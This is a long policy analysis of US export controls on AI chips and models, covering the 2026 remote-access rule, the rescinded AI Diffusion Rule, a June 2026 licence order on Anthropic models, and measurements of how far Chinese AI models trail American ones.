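Companies and banks began reacting long before the February deadline. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. The Dubai company Damac, which provides data-centre infrastructure to Alibaba, gave up a $49 million land deal in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* reports that a loan of up to $3.1 billion for an Indonesian cloud company has stalled while the banks ask whether the company can legally receive its chips. Lenders are asking similar questions about a site in South Korea intended for the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu.

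BIS had also been refusing to approve new supply. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Those chips would have roughly doubled the compute that ChinaTalk estimates China uses abroad.

Much depends on enforcement. The Commerce Department had only eight export-control officers at embassies worldwide in 2025, one of them in Southeast Asia. It expects to have 20 by the end of 2026 and could have 65 a year later if Congress provides the money.

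The six-month effect in ChinaTalk's title is a delay in compute, meaning how much later China's large clusters would reach a given total computing power because of the rule. Each additional 10% of rented compute that the rule actually stops adds a bit more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay implies that the rule stops just over half. The delay in capability would be shorter, because methods keep improving in the meantime. If compute grows 2.5× a year and efficiency triples each year, a six-month delay in compute adds less than three months to the capability lag.

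American developers may gain some of the chips that Chinese companies lose, since data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours now need other customers. That would do little to lengthen the American lead, because the whole pool of rented chips equals only about 5% of the chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

### GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

The first reports of delayed models came a week after the rule took effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, relies on anonymous people familiar with the companies. Two of them said Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but was behind schedule. The model has about 3 trillion parameters. One of the two blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation and said the new rule could push the release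 into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Moonshot has released a major model every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. On that schedule, K4 would appear in January 2027, but a person who knows the company's operations expected it around mid-2027. Moonshot rents its training compute, mostly overseas, and this person said that capacity in China could not replace it. Moonshot expects the interval between major releases to grow to a year or more if it loses all of its overseas compute. It has already abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Moonshot did not comment on the delays.

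This evidence is thin because the dates are forecasts by a few unnamed people, and insiders might prefer to blame Washington for their company's own engineering problems. But two executives have spoken publicly. According to the Hindustan Times, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years.

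The remote-access rule can't explain why GLM-5.5 missed its November date, because the rule took effect on 19 November and existing data centres may continue to serve Z.AI until February. The same is largely true of K4 if it misses January, although Moonshot may have planned to train K4 on the chips in Indonesia.

### Distillation as another cause of delay

American developers' efforts to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models began to slow Chinese projects before the rule took effect. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

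Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance, and told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture. Anthropic also has an interest in the dispute, since it campaigns for tighter controls on compute and for action against distillation. But one of Reuters' sources said that Moonshot had started distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. If so, Moonshot uses distillation now, though it may not have done so for K3.

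Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that American safeguards against distillation should have an effect sooner than American limits on rented compute, because they make post-training harder and so delay the smaller updates between major releases. He said the limits on rented compute should mainly affect pretraining, the long first stage of building a flagship model.

The quantities support this distinction. If each of the 200 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 200 billion tokens. That is a lot for post-training but very little for pretraining, which uses trillions. GLM-5.5 doesn't fit the distinction perfectly, since it is a flagship model that the safeguards reportedly delayed. Flagship models need post-training too, so either measure can delay a release.

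### Why small developers are more exposed

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips, and they have priority for the best Chinese ones. They also have profitable businesses that can pay for a bad year in AI. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.AI are not profitable and need to keep releasing new models to raise money. Ivan Su, a Morningstar analyst, told the Hindustan Times that "stalling out is an existential risk" for such companies.

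The exemption for recommender systems also favours the large companies. DayOne, which runs the two biggest sites in Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from one short-video company, almost certainly ByteDance. If BIS lets ByteDance keep some of that capacity to recommend videos, ByteDance can use more of its other chips to train models. Moonshot couldn't free up chips this way because it has no comparable business.

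If compute grows 2.5× and efficiency triples each year, the lag formula puts a company that loses a fifth of its compute about 1.3 months further behind, and one that loses four-fifths nearly 10 months.

How easily a company can adapt to the change depends on more than its size. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Alibaba and Moonshot both rely heavily on overseas data centres. Z.AI and DeepSeek are smaller than Alibaba but have worked with Huawei to use its chips, which should make adapting easier for them.

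China could therefore end up with fewer frontier projects as well as later ones. If Moonshot and MiniMax ran out of money, the number of model families at or near the frontier would fall from five to three. But the survivors might be stronger, because they could hire engineers from the failed companies and take over those companies' share of the Chinese chip supply. A Shanghai investor quoted by the Hindustan Times suggested that some engineers might leave the country instead.

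### What 2027 could show

Chinese and American researchers estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about six months. The next few flagship releases should give some evidence of whether the rule has lengthened that lag. The table shows roughly what to expect if each explanation is correct.

| Explanation | Release dates | Capability scores | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule delays projects | Kimi K4 appears in mid-2027 or later, and other flagships that depend on rented chips also slip | New flagships match American models that are nine or more months old | Developers have fewer large clusters |
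| Safeguards against distillation delay projects | Smaller updates slip from early 2027 | Models lose ground mainly in skills that come from post-training | Little change |
| Developers move to other countries | K4 appears by about March | The lag stays near six months | Nvidia chips outside Southeast Asia |
| Developers move to Chinese chips | One late flagship, then normal intervals | The lag grows and then shrinks | Flagships trained entirely on Chinese chips |

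Scores on independent tests are better evidence than release dates, because a company can keep to its schedule by releasing a smaller model. While GLM-5.5 was behind schedule, Z.AI released GLM-5.4 in late November by building on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. But the scores will be noisy, and if the rule adds less than three months to the average Chinese lag, one unusually good or bad model could hide the effect.

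Comparing Moonshot with Z.AI would be more informative, because both face accusations of distillation and the same American safeguards, but Moonshot appears to depend much more on rented chips. If Moonshot falls further behind than Z.AI in the second half of 2027, the rule is the more likely cause. The effect should not appear sooner, because a flagship model takes months to train.

Moonshot is already trying to rent more computing power in Europe, and a Chinese consultancy has suggested Japan and Kazakhstan as alternatives. The licence requirement applies in all these places, so renting there would help Moonshot only if BIS grants licences or fails to enforce the rule. According to the investment bank Natixis, cited in The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*, deals in Japan are under review and ByteDance's data centres in Finland may be covered. The rule has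 a clearer gap for data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exports. ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this.

Chinese chips can't replace the rented ones quickly. The rented pool of 1.2 million H100e is larger than Huawei's expected output for 2026, which Epoch AI puts at 880,000. Beijing could make up about half the loss by releasing the 600,000 H200s reported to be in Hong Kong. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term but thinks the move to domestic chips could make China's AI industry less vulnerable later.

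People in the industry told the *Wall Street Journal* that small data-centre companies that rent chips only to Chinese customers might find it more profitable to smuggle those chips into China than to look for new customers. China would then have less rented compute and more smuggled compute, with little change in the total. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are, which should make such smuggling harder.

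## The AI Diffusion Rule and AI projects outside the United States and China

Nearly two years before the remote-access rule, the Biden administration tried to regulate data centres in third countries much more broadly. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exemptions for some countries and buyers. The Trump administration dropped the rule before anyone had to comply with it. It is still the most direct attempt to use export controls to limit how many countries can train frontier models.

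### Three groups of countries

Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the AI Diffusion Rule was meant to keep "frontier AI training infrastructure" in the United States and closely allied countries while spreading American AI around the world. BIS divided countries into three groups and treated each company as belonging to the country of its ultimate parent.

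| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close allies | The US and 18 others, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No cap | Few restrictions |
| Middle tier | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the UAE | Capped | Only for allied companies that store them securely |
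| Embargoed | China, Russia, Iran and others | Almost none | None |

According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), each middle-tier country could import chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million between 2025 and 2027. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* adds that a government could get up to twice as much by making security commitments to the United States. Small orders did not count towards the cap.

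Chips that went to approved data-centre operators did not count toward the caps on middle-tier countries. A company from an allied country could get a single approval to build throughout the middle tier, but it had to keep at least 75% of its advanced chips in the allied group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their advanced chips in the United States. A middle-tier company could apply to build in one named country, with its own allocation there, if it met a long list of requirements on ownership, staff, suppliers and computer security.

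The control on weights applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, except those weaker than the best open model. BIS also claimed authority over models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this, or that foreign developers would find out about it. People in other countries could still use American models over the internet.

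### What the middle-tier cap would have bought

A cap of 790 million TPP is about 50,000 H100e. In early 2025 the largest American cluster, xAI's, had four times as many. Clusters have since grown much larger. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study by two University of Surrey academics, describes 100,000 chips as the normal size of a frontier cluster in 2026 and puts xAI's Colossus 2 at about 550,000. The table converts both figures to H100e, assuming the chips are Nvidia B200s, each equivalent to about 2.3 H100s.

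| Allowance or cluster | H100e |
|---|---|
| Small orders, per company per year | 1,700 |
| Country cap for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| Country cap with security commitments | 100,000 |
| Approved middle-tier operator, per country, to 2027 | 320,000 |
| xAI's cluster, early 2025 | 200,000 |
| Typical frontier cluster, 2026 | 230,000 |
| Colossus 2, 2026 | 1.25 million |

At 40% of their top speed, 50,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months. A country that bought its whole allocation in 2025 and gave it to one project could therefore have trained a model large enough for BIS to control. But if frontier runs have grown 5× a year since then, an equivalent run in late 2026 would take the same chips more than three years.

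The lag formula gives a similar result. If compute grows 2.5× and efficiency triples each year, a project using the full cap would have been about 8 months behind xAI's cluster in early 2025 and would be about 19 months behind Colossus 2 now. The cap would have had little effect at first and a large effect later, because BIS fixed it for three years while the leaders kept building larger clusters.

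Approved operators could have stayed much closer to the frontier. The figure of 320,000 comes from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Gibson Dunn says BIS set these allocations about 12 months behind the clusters it expected frontier training to need. By the formula, an operator that used its whole allocation for one project would have been only five to seven months behind in capability. The rule would therefore still have allowed nearly simultaneous projects in the Gulf or India, provided their owners accepted American supervision. It would have limited unsupervised projects much more than projects in general.

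### Would caps have meant fewer projects or more?

Defenders of the rule expected it to keep the largest clusters in a few places. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) says the agency published limits for three years ahead partly because of the risk of "unchecked proliferation" of such clusters. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that Malaysia alone was adding about three gigawatts of data centres, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that many of their customers were Chinese.

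Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, argued in the same discussion that BIS could not find diverted chips without knowing where the rest were, and that only a worldwide scheme would provide that information. (Any treaty to limit compute would need the same information.) Lennart Heim of RAND added that the rule could reduce paperwork, since Microsoft would need one approval instead of a licence for every shipment.

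Critics expected the caps to backfire. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) predicted that putting frontier AI off-limits to most countries might have the opposite of its intended effect. Chipmakers said the caps would push countries towards China. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate that the rule had signaled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily rely on the United States for AI.

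The most detailed critique is Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). It reports the defenders' argument that the 50% and 7% limits would change little at first, because well over half of the world's AI compute was already in the United States, but finds the rule highly interventionist and likely to become obsolete as AI changed. The rule split the European Union's single market by putting Poland, Austria and the Baltic states in the middle tier. Rhodium Group expected friction with Washington to encourage more ambitious national AI programmes at a time when DeepSeek had just shown developers everywhere a cheaper way to build a good model.

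The three predictions are that countries would buy Chinese chips, use Chinese models, or build their own frontier models. Chinese chips were not a realistic option for most buyers. Rhodium Group found Huawei building data centres in the Middle East and North Africa, but none had the hardware for AI, and Huawei still cannot make enough chips for its customers at home. Countries could realistically use Chinese models, since anyone can download them, but running a downloaded copy of DeepSeek does not create a new frontier project.

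The prediction that caps would multiply frontier projects therefore depends on countries building their own, and they would have needed the chips the rule limited to do so. China could use its own chip industry, and India could buy transputers when it couldn't get the Cray supercomputer it wanted. The closest substitute in 2025 was Nvidia's H20, which did not count towards the cap. But a country would have needed more than 330,000 H20s to double the computing power the cap allowed, and the H20 is poor at the first stage of training.

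The rule put no cap on chips for companies based in France, Britain, Japan, South Korea or Canada, which had some of the best prospects of training frontier models outside the United States and China. Rhodium Group thought the real targets were the UAE and Saudi Arabia, both of which had announced plans to train such models. The rule might have prevented two or three projects, but it could not have kept the total as small as its defenders predicted if several allies had decided to compete.

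### What happened without the rule

The Commerce Department dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. It promised a replacement, but none followed. In March 2026 the department withdrew a draft rule that would have required permission for chip exports worldwide (Eastland, 2026, *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*). Under that draft, anyone seeking 200,000 or more Nvidia GB300s in one country would probably have had to negotiate with the US government and invest in American data centres.

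The AI Diffusion Rule remained law, though unenforced, until BIS formally repealed it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster note that BIS kept two parts of it: an exemption for companies that make and assemble chips, and its worldwide authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. According to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exports of advanced chips to about 40 countries already required licences under other rules, and BIS added the five countries with a high risk of diversion when it repealed the rule.

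The Gulf states made the largest deals. The UAE has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024 and has an agreement with Washington for a five-gigawatt campus. Five gigawatts could power roughly 30 clusters of 100,000 chips each, and the chips allowed under the cap would have used less than 1% of that power. Saudi Arabia's state company HUMAIN plans 2.2 gigawatts of capacity.

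These deals also came with conditions, so in practice the US government replaced published limits with private negotiation. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, the Gulf licences reportedly required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar the buyer spent at home. For a project with a fixed budget, that would halve the number of chips it could buy for itself and add about four months to its lag, although the money spent in America might still earn a return.

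Other governments have had less money or different aims:

- **European Union:** It wants to raise €200 billion for AI and build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each.
- **Britain:** It plans to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and British firms are building an open-weight national model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer.

- **India:** It supports models such as Sarvam, which handles Indian languages.
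- **Japan:** It is paying for selected domestic models and computing power as a fallback.
- **Kenya:** It uses its geothermal power to attract foreign-run data centres.

Many of these programmes train models, including the UAE's Falcon family and Sarvam, but neither of these is at the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an April 2026 index from CNAS in which all fifty top-ranked models come from the United States or China. They conclude that no other country is credibly on the way to frontier capability of its own. Most programmes adapt open models or provide space and power for foreign models. About 70% of the projects in the index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

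The number of countries with frontier projects did not rise in the 18 months after the United States dropped the caps. This is some evidence against the defenders' fear that unrestricted chip sales would spread such projects, but large data centres take years to build and the Gulf campuses are mostly unfinished. It is weaker evidence about the critics' prediction, because nobody had to comply with the caps.

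Governments seem to want their own AI whether or not the United States limits their chips, which suggests that caps were not the main motive for national programmes. The UAE and Japan together account for over two-thirds of the government AI investment in the index, and the rule would have capped only the UAE. France was on the list of favoured allies when it announced €109 billion of private AI investment in February 2025.

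### The June 2026 controls on finished models

A country that can't buy enough chips can still use American models, and a chip cap would probably make it depend on them more. If it could also lose access to those models, it would have a stronger reason to build its own.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give access to its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Reports suggested that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards, exposing their ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies that used them through the big cloud platforms also lost access, some in the middle of a task.

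Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with tighter safeguards.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have been less strict toward allies than the June order. It restricted copies of the weights and included published thresholds and exemptions for allies. The June order restricted use of a running model, with no published criteria and, at first, no exceptions. Woodward and Rogoyski report French President Macron's warning that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

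They compare the episode to satellite navigation. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000, it could still deny the service in a crisis. So Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems (Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou). Europe had been allied with the United States for decades but was still not reassured enough to rely on GPS alone.

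The GPS comparison is good evidence about why governments would want their own frontier models, but weaker evidence about whether they will build them. A navigation satellite works for many years after launch, while a frontier model can fall behind within months, so a country would have to keep paying for new ones. Governments also have a much cheaper fallback than Europe had with GPS, since they can download an open model and run it on their own machines. Moonshot says that running its Kimi K3 model, whose weights were due for release in July 2026, takes a system of 64 or more chips.

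K3 cannot fully replace the leading American models. In a test by the British and American governments' AI institutes, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But a somewhat weaker model may be enough for a government that mainly wants protection against another sudden withdrawal. Washington could weaken that protection too, as it was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves.

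The June order might also be a one-off, since American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and have good reason to oppose another. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt this because governments tend to reuse powers they have used once. Either way, six months is too short for the order to have produced a new frontier cluster.

### How far money and hardware limit national projects

Woodward and Rogoyski think frontier training is unrealistic for countries that start with little or no AI capability. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts, and a one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion. The cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown by a factor of 3.5 each year since 2020 and should pass $1 billion by 2027. Research staff add a great deal to the cost, and many of the best researchers are already in the United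 States.

Even Britain, a rich country with strong researchers, is far from having a frontier cluster. Such a cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as the British supercomputer Isambard-AI, which draws about 5 megawatts. Britain's £1.1 billion hardware plan would pay for at most about half of one frontier cluster, and the national supercomputer in that plan is due in 2030.

Better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a determined government can always build a model that performs as well as last year's. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that most countries instead spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on running and adapting existing models, and negotiate guarantees of access with the US government.

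This conclusion is convincing for small countries but too strong for the richest buyers. The UAE is limited less by money than by its need for American permission to obtain chips, so the US government can largely decide whether the country's campus hosts American companies or trains a rival's model.

In the European Union, the obstacle is instead that countries that each want a gigafactory would have to give up control of it to a single project. Current European plans spread the gigafactories among different consortia. If each gigafactory has 100,000 B200s, one would support a project about 10 months behind Colossus 2. If they open in two years with the same chips, while the leader's compute grows 2.5× a year, each would be about 21 months behind. Five working on one model would be just under a year behind, assuming that training across several sites works well and that Europe learns new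 methods as quickly as the Americans. The hardware for all five would cost $15 billion to $25 billion, well within the €200 billion Europe hopes to raise.

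## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The United States imposed its recent controls partly to keep Chinese models behind American ones, so the lag between them is the first outcome to compare. Epoch AI tracks this lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

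Government testers get similar results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap for that model, which came out in June. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that a British government test of skills useful in cyberattacks put two leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

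| Test | Chinese model | American model at about that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber skills | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, ECI | Kimi K3, July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

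A seven-month lag is also a larger gap in capability than it used to be. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At those rates, the gap has grown from about 3.5 points to about 8.

The lag also depends on how it is measured. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes how long ago the leader had the follower's current ability from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current ability. Nearly all published figures measure the first, and the second can be much longer. By Epoch AI's count, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have been four months and 8 points behind closed models since January 2026. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain about 8 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

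### Why the measurements disagree

Some measurements show almost no gap. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) describes Stanford University's annual AI report, which found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had largely closed. According to an AI-generated summary on the same page, R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4% in February 2025, and the best Chinese model trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 2.7% in March 2026. If these figures are right, the gap grew between those dates.

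The percentages mean very little. They appear to come from ratings based on people choosing the better of two answers. Such ratings have no natural zero, so only the difference in points matters. A gap of 2.7% of Claude's 1,503 points is about 40 points, which on the usual scale means people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

Voters who compare two models mostly judge tasks that both can do, and they can't easily check a hard proof or a long program. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, from The Decoder, gives the clearest example. Kimi K3 came first in a vote on web-page design, ahead of every American model, but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in a mathematics test where some American models scored close to 90%.

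Public benchmarks have a different weakness in that developers can train for them. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on, and a high score can raise a Chinese developer's share price. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with this. The model scored 91% on a public set of science questions, the same as Claude Opus 4.8, but 42% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, where Claude scored 61%.

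In October 2026 the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash looked competitive on one index and far behind on another. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that it trailed Anthropic's model by 3% on LiveBench, where the Chinese deficit had been 15% earlier in the year. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had just rebuilt its own index so that 60% of the weight came from private tests or hidden answers. V4.1 Flash scored 32 on it, against 58 for the leader, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The rebuilt index also contains more long practical tasks, so training on public questions probably explains only part of the difference between the two results.

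Release dates can understate the American lead because labs have their models before they release them. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited launch in April. scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match it around March 2027, 11 months after the launch and more than 12 months after staff got it.

Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, when, scaling01 argues, American companies were holding back their best models, and this matters for judging it. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought the gap between Chinese and American AI was down to a few weeks, according to Xataka's *China ha alcanzado a EEUU en IA de frontera*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months. By September, newer American models had pushed K3 from third to ninth in the Artificial Analysis ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world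 debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

The longer estimate has held up better. In late November, the best American model scored 65 on the rebuilt index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and predicts that the Chinese lag will reach up to nine months.

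### How many projects reach the same level

Epoch AI's scores up to 13 August 2026 also allow a count of near-simultaneous projects. For each of four models that set a new record, the table shows how many developers, including the first, had a model that reached the same score within 6 months and within 12 months.

| Record | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1 American | 2 American |
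| o1, December 2024 | 3 American | 4 American, 3 Chinese |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 American | 6 American, 4 Chinese |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 2 American, 2 Chinese | Too early to count |

The scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, which could change the result in close cases. Google missed the six-month window in the last row by eight days, and xAI came within a tenth of a point of the required score on 12 August.

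The number of projects rose from two to ten while the United States was tightening its controls, an increase too large to be noise. Most of the ten were American, so export controls could not have prevented them, and no developer outside the United States and China reached any of these levels in time. The count for late 2026 is less certain because newer scores are missing. By August 2026, eight developers, five American and three Chinese, had passed the record of November 2025, so at least those eight were still within a year of the leader at the end of November 2026. If Tom's Hardware is right that the Chinese developers' lag is growing, none of them was still within six months.

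The four Chinese developers that matched GPT-5 (Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek) did so between 7 April and 31 July 2026, eight to twelve months after OpenAI but less than four months apart from one another. This timing is roughly what one would expect if a restriction held several companies to similar amounts of compute, but it could also arise because they share methods and may distil the same American models.

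Mehran Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American leaders with a rotating cast of dozens in China. Only four Chinese companies reached GPT-5's level, far fewer than dozens, but Gul is right that the lead rotates. In late 2025 CAISI also saw a growing number of Chinese companies at the domestic frontier. Slowing any one of them would do little to lengthen the American lead over China as a whole.

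### Testing the lag formula

The lag formula uses R, the leader's compute divided by the follower's. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that China had 2.8 million H100e. In the same month, Epoch AI described 1 million H100e as about 5% of the world's total, which makes the total about 20 million. If the leader has all the compute outside China, R is about 6. If compute and efficiency both triple each year, the predicted lag is about 10 months.

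The measured average of seven months is shorter than the formula predicts, but not by enough to refute it. The other growth rates used earlier give predictions from 6 to 11 months, and ChinaTalk's range for Chinese compute, 1.8 million to 4.8 million, widens that to 4 to 14 months. Those are also the shortest and longest lags Epoch AI has measured, so almost any plausible result would have been consistent with the formula.

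National totals are also a poor guide to R for a single project. Jensen Huang has argued that China already has enough compute for frontier AI because it can connect more chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that a single total is an incomplete measure. China's total is divided among many companies and includes chips smuggled in small lots, rented clusters in Malaysia, and Huawei chips that are hard to train on. The American total is divided too, and much of it is used to serve customers.

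Figures for single training runs fit the formula much worse. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 16 times as much compute as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking. With an R of 16, the formula predicts a lag of 15 months if compute and efficiency each triple every year. Moonshot's model came out in November 2025, less than seven months after an American model first scored as high. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, but it would have to be several times too high to explain the difference between the predicted and actual lags. xAI's Grok 4 used roughly 120 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored less than one point higher.

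One training run is a small share of a project's work. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, quotes a SemiAnalysis estimate that the first stage of training used 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and is projected to use 7% in late 2026.

Other omitted factors shorten the lag. Besides using distillation and open models, a follower can skip experiments that the leader has shown to be dead ends. American companies may also spend longer on safety tests before release, which scaling01 thinks could hide about a month of their lead. Poor chips, scattered clusters and secret methods lengthen the lag, but the factors that shorten it seem to have been stronger overall. At tripling rates, a seven-month lag corresponds to an R of 3.6, so Chinese developers have done about as well as if they had two-thirds more compute than ChinaTalk estimates.

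### The cases side by side

The table covers historical and recent attempts to withhold hardware. "Years to a substitute" is the time from the restriction to the first workable replacement, even if it was a poor one.

| Case | Share of supply controlled | Knowledge already held | Target's industry | Leakage | Years to a substitute | Effect on timing | Effect on number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
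| Uranium ore, 1940s | 97% of current output | Most of the physics, plus espionage | Strong on state orders | Ore found in Germany | 1–2 | About 1 year | None |
| Centrifuges, from 1960 | Best machines, not simple ones | Published designs | Ordinary workshops | Khan's network | 1–2 for a prototype | Small, except for weak states | Nine working programmes in a decade |
| Soviet computing | Many Western machines | Strong in design | Poor at mass production | Purchases and theft | About 8 for the IBM clone | Lag of 7–9 years, cause disputed | No clear effect |
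| India's Cray, 1980s | Whole machines, not parts | Public research | No advanced chips | Legal processor sales | 4 | A few years | Rose to about a dozen builders |
| Chinese supercomputers, from 2015 | US chips for listed buyers | High | Own processors | Other buyers exempt | 3 for Tianhe-2 | 3 years for one machine | One of three later teams apparently stopped |
| AI chips, 2022–23 | Most of the market, with a loophole | High | Few good chips | H800s, then smuggling | Under 1 | Unknown | No clear effect |
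| Chipmaking machines, from 2019 | All EUV, most other top tools | Partial | Growing | TSMC dies, foreign HBM | Probably over 10 for EUV | Chips 3–4 years behind | Domestic chips for about one project before 2030 |
| H20 and H200, 2025–26 | Nvidia's supply, then Beijing's permits | High | Short of memory | Smuggling | Under way | Small so far | Could bring buyers level |
| Rented chips, 2026 | Most large foreign clusters | High | Too few chips to replace them | US sites, smuggling | Unknown | Under 3 months, forecast | Perhaps fewer |
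| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Most of the world, on paper | Varied | Almost none | Not tested | None | None | None visible |

A target's ability to manufacture a replacement in quantity explains the differences in delay better than its knowledge or the share of supply under control. The targets usually had most of the knowledge they needed. The Soviet Union could design a good computer but struggled to mass-produce one, and China is in a similar position with AI chips. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its main AI chip, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The share of supply under control is a poor guide to the delay. Groves had nearly all the ore then being mined and gained perhaps a year, while the embargo on Soviet computing had many exceptions and the Soviet lag lasted for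 decades.

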